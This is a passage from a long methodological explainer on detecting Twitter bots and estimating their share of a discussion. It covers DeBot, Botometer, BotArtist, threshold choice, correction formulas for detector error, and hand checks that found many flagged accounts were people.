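Next, DeBot looks for accounts with similar signals. It compares each signal with a single reference signal, picked at random, at time shifts of up to 20 seconds in either direction. Checking every pair of accounts would take too long, since 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs. Signals from synchronized accounts will resemble the reference to the same degree at the same shifts. DeBot sorts the results into numbered buckets and marks accounts that repeatedly share buckets as suspicious.

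This shortcut also catches many innocent accounts, so DeBot then follows everything the suspicious accounts do for another two hours, whether or not it involves the keywords. It drops accounts with fewer than ten actions and compares the rest pair by pair with dynamic time warping, a method that can stretch or compress parts of a signal slightly to find the best match. Accounts that match almost perfectly form a group. DeBot reports every member of a group as a bot and clears any account that matches no other.

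Suppose account A tweets ten times between noon and one o'clock, with the first three tweets at 12:00:41, 12:05:10 and 12:14:02. Account B also tweets ten times, with the first three at 12:00:44, 12:05:14 and 12:14:05. B is three seconds behind A seven times and four seconds behind three times. Each account's signal has 3,600 numbers, one per second, with a 1 for each second in which the account tweeted and a 0 for every other second. The 1s never fall in the same second, so the correlation between the signals, which would be 1 if they were identical, is about 0. Shifting B's signal three seconds earlier lines up seven of the ten tweets and raises the correlation to 0.7. Time warping also lines up the other three, which leaves no difference between the signals, and DeBot reports both accounts as bots.

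According to the patent, the chance that two unrelated users with ten actions each in an hour match to the second is about 10⁻³⁵. The 20-second tolerance makes an accidental match much more likely. If one user's ten tweets are well spread out and the other's are posted at random times, the chance that each tweet falls within 20 seconds of a different one of the first user's is about one in 7.5 trillion. That is negligible even when thousands of accounts are compared.

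### When people look synchronised, and which bots DeBot misses

These calculations assume that users act independently, but people on Twitter react to the same events and to each other. Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen (2017), in *Temporal Patterns in Bot Activities*, allow for this with a formula for the probability *p* that at least one pair of human users matches by accident:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *qⁿ*)(1 − 2*qⁿ*) … (1 − *Nqⁿ*)

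Here *n* is the number of synchronous posts in an hour, *q* is the probability that a user acts on seeing another's post, and *N* is the number of users. With a billion users and a *q* of 0.25, *p* is about 35 per cent for 30 posts but less than one in a million for 40. Under this method, 40 synchronous tweets in an hour are therefore enough to declare two accounts bots.

The method in the patent, however, keeps accounts with as few as ten actions. With a *q* of 0.25, the chance that two given users match ten times is about one in a million. Ten thousand users form 50 million pairs, so about 48 pairs would match by accident. DeBot would still not flag most of them, because it compares everything the accounts do, and a single unmatched tweet usually prevents a match. The people it might wrongly flag are those who do nothing for two hours except retweet the same star or politician as soon as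 a post appears.

DeBot may have misclassified people as bots in April 2016, when it flagged about 12,000 accounts over two days instead of its usual 1,500 a day. Most of them supported one of three pop groups during an awards show at which fans voted for the "Best Fan Army". Chavoshi and colleagues concluded that somebody had used bots to promote the groups or manipulate the vote, but their analysis doesn't rule out thousands of excited fans posting the same hashtags. An election rally or a televised debate could prompt similar posting.

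People's accounts can also post in perfect synchrony when an outside application tweets for them, as some supporters allowed in the 2017 British general election. DeBot correctly detects that software sent those tweets, but each account has a real person behind it. DeBot also merges groups from different periods if they share a single member, so one such account can bring in others and spread a mistake from one group to a larger one.

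The 2016 DeBot paper put the detector's precision at 94 per cent. According to *On-Demand Bot Detection and Archival System* (2017), by Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen, Twitter suspended roughly 45 per cent of a set of flagged accounts within 12 weeks, and Botometer's forerunner scored 59 per cent of the set at 0.5 or more. DeBot's developers also asked online workers to compare fifty random pairs of flagged accounts, and 94 per cent of the synchronised tweets shared the same information. That confirms the accounts posted the same things at the same time, but not that they were bots, since two fans retweeting the same singer would also pass this check.

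None of these checks measures what share of bots DeBot finds, and it is bound to miss many. It can't detect a bot that works alone, however obviously automated, because it needs at least two accounts to compare. It also misses bots that don't use the chosen keywords, take fewer than ten actions while it is collecting data, or act more than 20 seconds apart. A DeBot count is therefore best read as the number of synchronised accounts, not an estimate of all the bots in a discussion.

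DeBot had collected over 730,000 accounts by March 2017, according to the University of New Mexico's *What is DeBot?* page. It depended on Twitter's live stream, so anyone running it today would need to pay X for the data.

### Posting-rate rules

The simplest detectors count tweets. For the 2016 US election, Howard, Kollanyi and Woolley of Oxford University's computational propaganda project classed an account as highly automated if it tweeted at least 50 times a day with election hashtags. A rule like this needs no training data, and anyone can check the result.

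But 50 tweets a day is only one every 19 minutes over 16 waking hours, and a committed supporter can retweet that many in a few minutes. The ordinary users in Chavoshi and colleagues' comparison group averaged 5.1 tweets in two hours, which would come to about 40 if they kept it up all day. The rule also misses bots that each tweet only a little, even if together they post thousands of tweets.

Faster rates are better evidence. Nobody can type tweets half a second apart, or post every four seconds for hours on end, as one account in the DeBot archive did. Regular timing is also evidence of a bot. One statistical test checks whether the minute and the second at which an account tweets are related. A person's tweets should show no link, but a program that runs on a schedule may well produce one. The test flagged 76 per cent of a set of accounts that DeBot had reported. It misses bots whose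 tweets are spread evenly over time.

### Coordination networks

Researchers can detect groups by similarities other than timing, such as posting the same text or retweeting the same messages in the same order. They choose a kind of behaviour, measure how similar each pair of accounts is, and link the pairs whose similarity is above some cutoff. Clusters of linked accounts are candidates for a coordinated campaign.

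The strongest evidence that accounts are coordinated is rare behaviour they share. Many unrelated accounts retweet a president, but two that share the same forty obscure links are probably connected. Searching for shared behaviour can find groups that Botometer misses, but it can't show whether software runs them. Paid writers working from one script, or volunteers who copy a party's suggested tweets, form the same kind of cluster as bots. A study that calls every member of such a cluster a bot is using the word for any coordinated account, whether or not it is automated.

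*BotHash* (2025) applies a similar idea to single accounts. It writes each account's activity as a string of letters, one for each type of action, and searches for the most similar strings among accounts already labeled. The method doesn't need the large amounts of training data that neural networks do. *BotHash* gives this as the reason for developing it, since platforms now restrict access to data.

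### Follower graphs and BotArtist

Other classifiers use the follower graph, a map of who follows whom. They start with a description of each account, based on its profile and often its tweets. A graph neural network then updates each description with information from the accounts connected to that account. After two rounds, the description also reflects accounts two steps away. An account with an ordinary profile can therefore look suspicious if most of the accounts it follows, or most of its followers, resemble bots.

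*BotArtist* (Shevtsov, Antonakaki and colleagues, 2023) lists F1 scores for many such classifiers on two large collections of labelled accounts, TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22. An F1 score combines sensitivity and precision into one number out of 100, and is low if either is low. The best graph classifiers reached about 88 on TwiBot-20, but none exceeded 58 on TwiBot-22. One of them, BotRGCN, fell from 87.3 to 57.5.

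Scores may be lower on TwiBot-22 because it has a smaller share of bots, not because its accounts are harder to classify. Bots make up 56 per cent of the labelled accounts in TwiBot-20 but only 14 per cent in TwiBot-22. A detector that flagged 90 per cent of bots and 20 per cent of people in both would have an F1 score of 87 on the first and 58 on the second, where it would flag more people than bots. The smaller share of bots could therefore explain a fall as large as BotRGCN's. Some other classifiers' scores fell much further, in one case from 88 to about 40, so the share of bots is unlikely to be the only reason for those falls.

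BotArtist, the detector that Shevtsov and colleagues built, uses only an account's profile, not its tweets or follower list, so it can score profiles that researchers saved years ago. It starts from 49 features, such as the number of digits in the screen name, the age of the account and the average number of tweets per day, and keeps the ones that help to separate bots from people. When researchers need new data from X, a profile costs about a hundredth as much as the tweets that Botometer needs.

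When Shevtsov and colleagues trained and tested BotArtist on nine datasets one at a time, its average F1 score was 83.2. When they trained a single model on all nine together, the average fell to 68.5. The second figure is more relevant to a political discussion, where nobody knows in advance which dataset the accounts resemble. The single model's scores ranged from under 17 on one dataset to 99 on another.

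Botometer averaged 63.5 in the same comparison, with scores ranging from 30.8 on one dataset to 96.1 on another. Its developers had trained it on both of these datasets and several of the others, so the comparison somewhat favors Botometer. On TwiBot-22, a later dataset, it scored 42.8, much lower than an AUC of 0.99 would suggest.

Shevtsov and colleagues used BotArtist to label 10.9 million accounts that had discussed the war in Ukraine between February 2022 and June 2023. None of the nine datasets consists of accounts from that discussion, so the figure of 68.5 is only a rough guide to how accurate the labels are.

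### Accounts with text from language models

Most of these detectors were built when bots copied text or filled in templates. Large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT can write new text for each tweet, which makes detectors that look for repeated or unnatural text less effective.

An early network of bots that used language models was found because some of them accidentally tweeted the models' refusals, which can begin with "as an AI language model". *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes a search for that phrase, which found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. Many of these accounts could have belonged to people quoting or joking about ChatGPT. But some repeatedly linked to the same three suspicious websites, and a search for those links led to a network of 1,140 accounts, which the researchers named fox8 after one of the sites.

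Coordination still exposed the fox8 accounts, which resembled one another and interacted among themselves. AI-text detectors failed to distinguish them from human accounts. The search could find only operators careless enough to post the AI's refusals, so it cannot be used to estimate how many others there were.

Later work has had more success with text, under better conditions. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) tested classifiers trained specifically on AI-written social media messages. They worked about equally well across platforms and in most languages, but were less accurate in Chinese. Length mattered more, with the best classifier's AUC about 7.5 per cent higher for messages of over 150 characters than for those of 50. This makes detection harder on Twitter, where many posts are short. Text from larger models was also harder to detect,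 so results from one year's models may overstate how well classifiers will detect text from the next year's.

Researchers have therefore turned back to behaviour. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) combines signs of AI-written text with profile data and the order of an account's actions. One of its measures is how much the record of those actions compresses. A repetitive record, such as post, retweet, retweet, post, retweet, retweet, shrinks more than a varied one, and bots tend to have repetitive records even when every message is original.

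*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) tested how much tweet text improves bot detection, using 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts. A detector that used only each account's history performed as well as one that also used its tweets, with no statistically significant difference. It did equally well after the researchers rewrote the bots' tweets to resemble human writing in measurable ways. This is encouraging for detectors such as BotArtist that ignore tweets. However, the experiment changed only the bots' text, so it doesn't test how well such detectors would work if language models also chose when an account posts and whom it follows.

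## Turning bot scores into a percentage

Once a detector has scored every account in a discussion, most studies choose a threshold, count the accounts that score above it as bots, and divide by the total number of accounts. If 1,350 of 10,000 accounts score above the threshold, the study reports a bot share of 13.5 per cent. This matches the true share only if the number of bots the detector misses equals the number of people it wrongly flags.

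Averaging the scores doesn't avoid the problem, because people's accounts rarely score zero. If a discussion has no bots and every person in it scores 0.2, averaging gives a bot share of 20 per cent when the true share is zero. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, simulated a classifier's scores for 20,000 items, 20 per cent of which belonged to the class being detected. Averaging the scores gave 39.7 per cent, because the other 80 per cent of items scored nearly 0.3 on average.

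### Choosing the threshold

Researchers most often set the threshold for counting an account as a bot at 0.5, according to the Botometer tutorial by Yang and colleagues, though some use 0.7 or 0.8. The choice can change the result greatly. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* reports scores for 521,991 accounts that followed German political parties in May 2019. Of these, 51.8 per cent counted as bots with a threshold of 0.76, and 67 per cent with a threshold of 0.5.

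Some researchers set the cutoff at a gap in the scores. *The Niche Connectivity Paradox* (2025) uses 0.5 because the scores in its data fell into two groups on either side of that value. But the 2020 version of Botometer pushes scores towards both ends of the scale, so a gap may come from the program rather than the accounts.

A better method is to label some accounts by hand, try every threshold on them, and keep the one that classifies the most accounts correctly. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* did this for its estimate of 9 to 15 per cent. The best threshold still depends on how common bots are among the labelled accounts. Suppose lowering the threshold catches another 10 per cent of the bots and wrongly flags another 2 per cent of the people. In a sample of 500 bots and 500 people, that corrects 50 errors and adds 10. With 50 bots and 950 people, it corrects 5 and adds 19, so the higher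 threshold classifies more accounts correctly.

*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* calls this circular reasoning, since researchers need to know how common bots are to choose the threshold they use to measure it. Botometer's complete automation probability has the same weakness. In *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) explain that it assumed 15 per cent of accounts were bots. They took that figure from *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, which had obtained it with an earlier version of Botometer.

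The objection is valid for studies that simply count flagged accounts. Researchers can still use a detector to estimate the share of bots by measuring its errors on accounts they have checked by hand and correcting the count.

### Where the threshold of 0.43 came from

A widely reused threshold, 0.43, comes from *Bots in the Twittersphere*, a report by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Wojcik, Messing and colleagues (2018) estimated that suspected bots posted 66 per cent of the links to popular websites on Twitter. They examined about 1.2 million tweets linking to 2,315 websites, posted from 27 July to 11 September 2017 by 140,545 accounts with English as their profile language.

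The 66 per cent is a share of links, not of accounts, and most of the links had nothing to do with elections. The figure was 90 per cent for pornographic sites, 76 per cent for sports sites and 57 per cent for news sites that covered politics. Pew's data on suspensions give a rough idea of the share of accounts. Twitter later suspended 7,226 of the accounts, of which Pew had flagged 5,592, and flagged accounts were 4.6 times as likely to be suspended as the rest. Those numbers imply that Pew flagged about 60,000 accounts, or 43 per cent of the total. (The match with the threshold is a coincidence.)

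According to its methodology, Pew Research Center chose a Botometer threshold of 0.43 after considering the developers' findings and running two tests of its own. The developers had found that thresholds between 0.43 and 0.49 maximised accuracy, with the lower value better for newer, more sophisticated bots. Pew's researchers first labelled 100 randomly chosen accounts by hand and found that a threshold of 0.37 classified the most accounts correctly, with a precision of 0.82 and a sensitivity of 0.86. They also tested 206 accounts labelled by two outside groups, adjusting for the proportion of bots in Pew's own sample. The best threshold in that test was about 0.42, which classified about 78 per cent of the accounts correctly.

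A detector that is wrong about one account in five can still estimate the number of bots well if its errors cancel out. At the precision and sensitivity from Pew's first test, for every 100 real bots, the detector flags 86 of them and 19 people, a total of 105 accounts. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* about the study, Wojcik says the team set the threshold to get the best overall average, not to decide whether particular accounts were bots.

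The errors cancel only where bots are about as common as in Pew's sample. In a discussion with ten times as many people for each bot, the same detector would flag about 190 people along with the 86 bots, and the count would be nearly three times too high. The threshold therefore suits accounts that tweet links to popular websites, and researchers need to test it again before using it for another discussion.

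Pew's cutoff of 0.43 was also chosen for one version of Botometer, the second, which ran from May 2016 to May 2018. The third version came out a month after Pew's report and put the scores on a new scale, because most of the old ones had bunched in the middle. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019) treats 0.3 on the new scale as equivalent to 0.5 on the old one. By that conversion, applying 0.43 to the new scores would be stricter than Pew's rule. The 2020 version changed the classifiers. Researchers have still reused 0.43, including in a study of tweets about the war in Ukraine.

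### Correcting for the detector's errors

Suppose 10,000 accounts discuss an election and 5 per cent of them are bots. The detector has a sensitivity of 0.80, so it flags 80 per cent of the bots, and a specificity of 0.90, so it leaves 90 per cent of the people unflagged.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| People | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| All accounts | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

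The apparent bot share is 13.5 per cent, nearly three times the true share. Of the 1,350 flagged accounts, 400 are bots, so precision is about 30 per cent. Most of the flagged accounts belong to people because, although the detector wrongly flags only one person in ten, there are 19 people for every bot.

The same arithmetic works for any discussion. Let *p* be the true share, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Bots contribute *p* · *Se* to the flagged share. People make up 1 − *p* of the accounts, and the detector wrongly flags 1 − *Sp* of them, so:

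flagged share = *p* · *Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms with *p* gives:

flagged share = *p*(*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + 1 − *Sp*

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (flagged share + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Wu and Resnick list this kind of correction as "adjusted classify and count". It requires *Se* + *Sp* to be greater than 1, which means that the detector flags a larger fraction of bots than of people. In practice, researchers know the flagged share but have only estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If a study flags 13.5 per cent of accounts and its detector has a sensitivity of 0.80, the result depends heavily on the specificity:

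| Specificity | Calculation | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.085 / 0.75 | 11.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.035 / 0.70 | 5.0% |
| 0.86 | −0.005 / 0.66 | −0.8% |

A negative share is impossible, but the result means the data are compatible with there being no bots. With a specificity of 0.86, the detector would flag 14 per cent of accounts, or 1,400, even if every one belonged to a person, and it flagged only 1,350.

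*Online Human-Bot Interactions* reports that its detector wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the people in its labelled data. If that rate held across Twitter, the detector would flag 15 per cent of accounts even if none were bots, which matches the paper's upper estimate. The rate across Twitter was probably lower, because the researchers labelled equal numbers of accounts from each tenth of the score scale, which gave them unusually many hard cases.

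Errors in sensitivity matter much less than errors in specificity when bots are rare. If the sensitivity in the example were 0.70 instead of 0.80, the estimate would rise from 5 to 5.8 per cent, and if it were 0.90, the estimate would fall to 4.4 per cent. Each percentage point of sensitivity affects 5 of the 500 bots, while each point of specificity affects 95 of the 9,500 people. A researcher with limited time should therefore spend most of it measuring how often the detector flags people as bots.

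### Why the margin of error is usually too small

Studies that give a margin of error often include only sampling error, which comes from examining some accounts and not others. If 13.5 per cent of 10,000 accounts are flagged as bots, the usual 95 per cent margin is about 0.7 percentage points either way. The correction formula widens the margin to about 1 point and puts the true share between 4 and 6 per cent, if the sensitivity and specificity are exactly right.

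But researchers have to estimate the specificity too, often from far fewer accounts. Suppose they check 200 accounts that belong to people and find that the detector flagged 20 of them. The specificity is then 0.90, with a margin of about 4 points. At the top of that range, 0.942, the true share would be 10.4 per cent, and at the bottom it would be below zero, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 10 per cent. Collecting a million accounts instead of 10,000 would almost eliminate the sampling error but wouldn't narrow this range. Estimating the specificity to within 1 point would take about 3,500 hand-checked accounts.

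Even a large check can mislead if the checked accounts differ from those in the discussion, because the correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. Celebrities and journalists are easy to confirm as people, but they may tweet differently from a party's supporters on the night of a debate. Suppose the detector flags 5 per cent of the celebrities and 14 per cent of the supporters. If it flags 13.5 per cent of accounts in the discussion, a correction based on the celebrities would give an estimate of 11.3 per cent bots, even though the data are compatible with no bots.

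### From accounts to tweets

Once researchers have a share of accounts, they need to know how much each group posts to turn it into a share of tweets. Suppose that the 500 bots in the example post 10 tweets each and the 9,500 people post 2 each. The bots post 5,000 tweets and the people 19,000, so 5 per cent of the accounts produce about 21 per cent of the tweets. If *a* is the average number of tweets per bot and *b* the average per person, then:

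bots' share of tweets = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

*Red Bots Do It Better* flagged 21.1 per cent of the accounts as bots, and those accounts posted 30.6 per cent of the tweets. On average, a flagged account posted about 1.65 times as many tweets as an unflagged one.

Errors can be much larger for tweets than for accounts, because detectors may mistake very active people for bots. Suppose that the 950 people whom the detector wrongly flags are the busiest and post 10 tweets each, while the remaining people post about 1.1 each, so that the average is still 2. The flagged accounts then post 13,500 tweets, of which 4,000 come from bots and 9,500 from people. This is 56 per cent of all tweets, although bots post only 21 per cent. The correction formula works for tweets only if researchers also measure the detector's errors in tweets. Here the detector's specificity is 0.90 for accounts but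 only 0.50 for tweets, because the flagged people wrote half of all the tweets by people.

Researchers should therefore check the busiest accounts most carefully. In Pew's study, the 500 most active suspected bots posted 22 per cent of the links to news sites, or about 167 links each, while the 500 most active people posted 6 per cent. Reclassifying one of those suspected bots would change the result far more than reclassifying someone who posted a single link. To check whether automated posting by established media organisations explained its headline figure, Pew removed 1,980 verified accounts that Botometer had flagged. The share of links from suspected bots stayed at 66 per cent.

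### Reporting more than one threshold

Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots*, warn against picking an arbitrary threshold. They suggest repeating the analysis with several thresholds if a study has to divide accounts into bots and people.

The tutorial by Yang and colleagues shows why one threshold may not be enough. They collected 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies, SHIB and FLOKI, and 2,000 about Apple's shares. With a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets. With a threshold of 0.7, they posted a larger share of the Apple tweets. Many of the cryptocurrency tweets came from accounts that scored around 0.6, while more of the Apple tweets came from accounts that scored close to 1.

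Changing the threshold often affects percentages more than conclusions about behaviour. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017) found that the accounts spreading the most links to unreliable articles were more likely to be bots whatever threshold it used, but it describes its percentages as "naturally sensitive to the threshold". *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) repeats all its analyses at several thresholds, and reports that even at a strict threshold, 48 per cent of retweets came from bots. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) studies the Black Lives Matter discussion using thresholds of 0.65 and 0.75. At both thresholds, its simplest models link more contact with bots to fewer ties among people.

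Trends can also be more reliable than levels. *Brexit and bots* found the same relative rise in bots whether it counted the top 1 per cent of scores or the top 10 per cent. But even a constant error rate can make a rise look smaller than it is. If the true share in the example doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, the flagged share would increase by only about a quarter, from 13.5 to 17 per cent. The error rate may also change, since an event that excites people could make more of them tweet like bots.

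Similar percentages at different thresholds aren't evidence that the detector is right. If it gives a score of 0.9 to people who retweet all day, they will count as bots at thresholds of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.75.

Another option is to use two thresholds and leave the accounts between them unclassified. *#DebateNight* (2018), a study of the first presidential debate of 2016, counted accounts as human if they scored 0.2 or less and as bots if they scored 0.6 or more. Excluding the doubtful cases makes comparisons between bots and people cleaner. But leaving them out of the total when calculating the percentage of bots amounts to assuming that bots are as common among them as among the classified accounts.

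### Estimating the share without a threshold

A threshold treats an account just above it the same as one with a score near 1, although the second is much more likely to be a bot. Calibration avoids this by estimating the chance that an account is a bot at each level of the score. Researchers divide the scores into bands, label a random sample of accounts from each band by hand, and apply the percentage of bots in each sample to the whole band:

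| Bot score | Accounts | Bots in the labelled sample | Estimated bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 8,000 | 1% | 80 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 1,500 | 10% | 150 |
| Above 0.7 | 500 | 54% | 270 |
| All | 10,000 | | 500 |

The estimated bot share is 5 per cent. Calibration does not require a final label for each account, and it also counts bots with low scores. In Wu and Resnick's simulation, where the true share was 20 per cent, calibration gave 20.4 per cent and the mean score gave 39.7 per cent. Calibration used up to 2,000 labelled items, spread across the score range. With a weaker classifier, it gave 19.7 per cent, but the margin of error was almost three times as wide.

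Reusing the calibration for another discussion is riskier. Wu and Resnick simulated a second dataset with a true share of 60 per cent and applied the percentage of bots at each score from the first. The estimate was 52.6 per cent with the strong classifier and 23.9 with the weak one. When bots become more common, they make up a larger share of the accounts at every score, so the old percentages are too low. A method that assumed stable error rates, as the correction formula does, came within a percentage point of the true share with both classifiers. But in another simulation, where error rates weren't stable, it estimated 98 per cent when the true share was 33. Researchers who can't be sure which assumption holds need to label a new sample for each discussion.

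*BotPercent*, which estimated the share of bots around Elon Musk's polls, describes a system for measuring a whole community's bot share. The system trains detectors on nine labelled datasets totalling 1.2 million accounts. Some detectors use profile data, some use text and some use the network of followers. The system calibrates each detector's scores, then combines them using weights learned from labelled accounts.

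Its developers tested it on ten communities from the TwiBot-22 benchmark, each with 10,000 accounts, half of them bots. On average it overestimated the bot share by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 23.8 without calibration. It classified only 73 per cent of individual accounts correctly, so the accuracy of its totals depended on errors in both directions cancelling out. Its estimates were also close to the true share in further tests where bots made up 10 to 90 per cent of accounts. But TwiBot-22 was part of its training data, so the system may do worse on unfamiliar communities.

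Despite the calibration, BotPercent's last step still uses a threshold to label each account as a bot or a person, then counts the bots. If 1,000 accounts each have a 30 per cent chance of being a bot, about 300 of them are bots, but the system would label all 1,000 as people. Adding up the probabilities would avoid this error. Wu and Resnick's framework, published a year later, adds them up, but they applied it to toxic comments, not bots.

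BotPercent also sampled 1,000 accounts per quarter from discussions of 11 political topics between 2012 and 2022. The average bot share was highest for immigration, at 6.89 per cent, and healthcare, at 6.66 per cent. An error of 3.9 points, the average in the test on balanced communities, would be more than half of either figure.

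## Checking whether flagged accounts are really bots

To correct an estimated bot share, researchers need to know how many bots their detector misses and how many people it mistakes for bots. Developers usually measure these errors on the same collections of labelled accounts that the detector learned from. Independent researchers have tested Botometer on other accounts and found many more errors. Its developers dispute some of the conclusions, but both sides agree that users should check some of a detector's results by hand.

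### Scoring accounts of a known type

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, chose mostly accounts that a person could classify at a glance. They took 516 members of the German parliament, 502 members of the US Congress, 928 obvious bots that mostly tweet in English, and 27 German-language bots. They added 2,161 accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled. From 3 March to 2 June 2019, they scored all 4,134 accounts once a day with the third version of Botometer.

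The table gives each combination's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person. Unlike the English score, the universal score ignores language.

| Accounts compared | Universal score | English score |
|---|---|---|
| US politicians and English-language bots | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Developers' own labelled accounts | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| German politicians and English-language bots | 0.77 | 0.82 |
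| German politicians and German bots | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| All accounts | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The English-language bots are the same in the first and third rows, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.77 comes entirely from the politicians. Botometer gave the Germans more bot-like scores than the Americans. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser conclude that it works better on American, English-language data, but language may not fully explain the difference. Most of the politicians it wrongly flagged were largely inactive, and Botometer struggles with inactive accounts. The American result may also overstate Botometer's accuracy. Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil report in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* that Botometer flagged 47 per cent of Congress members in April 2018 but only 0.4 per cent in May 2019. They suspect that the developers added those accounts to the training data as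 examples of people between the two dates.

A researcher can't work out from an AUC how many flagged accounts are bots. To find out, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled their data so that 15 per cent of the accounts were bots, and applied two thresholds from published studies, a universal score of 0.76 and a complete automation probability (CAP) of 0.25.

| Accounts and threshold | Flagged accounts that are bots | Bots that Botometer flags |
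|---|---|---|
| All accounts, score 0.76 | 59% | 20% |
| All accounts, CAP 0.25 | 55% | 29% |
| German politicians and English-language bots, score 0.76 | 24% | 10% |
| German politicians and English-language bots, CAP 0.25 | 30% | 18% |

In the third row, 100,000 accounts would include 15,000 bots. Botometer would flag about 1,500 of them, along with 4,750 people. Three-quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to people, yet the estimated bot share, about 6 per cent, would be less than half the true share of 15 per cent.

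The figures in the first column also depend on the assumption that 15 per cent of accounts are bots. If 5 per cent were bots, the figure in the first row would fall from 59 to about 30 per cent.

Scores also changed over time. Over the three months, 27.2 per cent of the English-language bots scored above 0.76 on some days and below it on others, as did 22.2 per cent of the German bots and 13.9 per cent of the developers' bots. Smaller shares of the human accounts crossed the threshold, at 7.4 per cent of German politicians, 3.1 per cent of the people in the developers' data and 0.6 per cent of US politicians. These percentages include accounts that crossed it only once in about 90 days, so fewer accounts would change category between any two days. But a researcher who repeats a study a month later can't expect to flag the same bots.

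Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then checked all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found only one with anything like automation, a woman whose Facebook posts also appeared on Twitter. According to the tutorial by Yang and colleagues, the developers trained the 2020 version partly on 875 bots and 499 politicians from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's collection. That probably improved the detector, but researchers can no longer use those accounts to test it independently. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that the 2020 version is better overall, but say that it still lacks adequate training data in other languages and that its scores may still drift.

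Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also advise against comparing the scores of whole groups, which is the method the developers prefer. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's data, groups with the same proportion of bots had differently shaped score distributions.

### Inspecting accounts that studies had counted as bots

Gallwitz and Kreil object to the usual study design, which they consider circular, as well as to Botometer's accuracy. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible calls an account a bot only if

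P(bot) × P(signs | bot) > P(person) × P(signs | person)

Here P(bot) is the share of accounts that are bots, and P(signs | bot) is the share of bots that show those signs. Suppose 30 per cent of bots and 6 per cent of people tweet at very regular intervals. If half of 1,000 accounts are bots, 150 bots and 30 people tweet this way, so "bot" is the better guess for any account that does. If only a tenth are bots, the numbers are 30 bots and 54 people, and "person" is the better guess. Classifying accounts therefore requires an assumption about how common bots are, although researchers can correct the count afterwards if they have measured the classifier's errors.

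To test Botometer's accuracy, Gallwitz and Kreil first ran it on the accounts of people whose identity was not in doubt. In May 2019, it flagged 12 per cent of Nobel laureates, 17.7 per cent of Reuters journalists and 35.9 per cent of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It also missed 60.7 per cent of the bots in Botwiki, a public catalogue of bots. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) defend the field against this and other criticism in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. Yang and his co-author Filippo Menczer helped build Botometer. Cresci and colleagues argue that public figures' accounts are unlike ordinary ones because social media teams often manage them, and that a critic can make any detector look bad by choosing the right examples.

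Gallwitz and Kreil concede that hand-picked lists can't show how a detector performs in a real discussion, so they also inspected accounts flagged by the methods of two published studies.

The first study, by Keller and Klinger, estimated that 9.9 per cent of the followers of seven German parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil couldn't get the list of accounts, so they repeated the study in May 2019 with the same Botometer threshold of 0.76. Botometer flagged 270,572 accounts, or 51.8 per cent. Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, which gave them 109 accounts. For each one, they looked for unusual timing, checked which programs it had tweeted from, and read its posts and its exchanges with other users.

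Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that none of the 109 flagged accounts was a bot. Over a fifth had tweeted only once. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never got an answer. The two researchers also found that any new account with a single tweet got a bot score close to the maximum.

The second study, by Dunn and colleagues, covered tweets about vaccines. The researchers had flagged 197,971 accounts, about 4 per cent of those they scored, and they shared the list. Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th account, which gave them 132, but 11 of these no longer existed. They used search engines, professional profiles and photographs to try to find out who ran the other 121. They found no sign of automation in 116, including accounts run by a trauma surgeon, a public health officer in Kampala and a Canadian society for the history of pharmacy.

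The other five used some automation. One listed research jobs in the Netherlands, and another retweeted anything with the hashtag #GreenEnergy. Gallwitz and Kreil report finding no social bots, because none of the five was an automated account posing as a person to manipulate opinion. If any largely automated account counts as a bot, up to five of the 121 were bots, which makes Botometer's precision about 4 per cent. If the 11 missing accounts were all bots too, precision would be 12 per cent.

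They also cite two hand checks by other researchers, both of tweets during the COVID-19 pandemic:

| Discussion | Accounts checked | How they were chosen | Automated accounts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| German party followers | 109 | flagged | 0 |
| Vaccines, 2017–2019 | 121 | flagged | 5 |
| Vaccines, pandemic | 68 | flagged | 1 |
| Mask-wearing | 500 | at random from all accounts | 0 |

The mask-wearing check has the best design, because it included accounts that Botometer hadn't flagged. The reviewers found no bots among 500 random accounts, but Botometer flagged 29 of them. If the reviewers were right about all 500, Botometer correctly left 94 per cent of the human accounts unflagged (its specificity). The true share of bots in that discussion was then probably below 1 per cent, whereas counting flagged accounts would have given 5.8 per cent.

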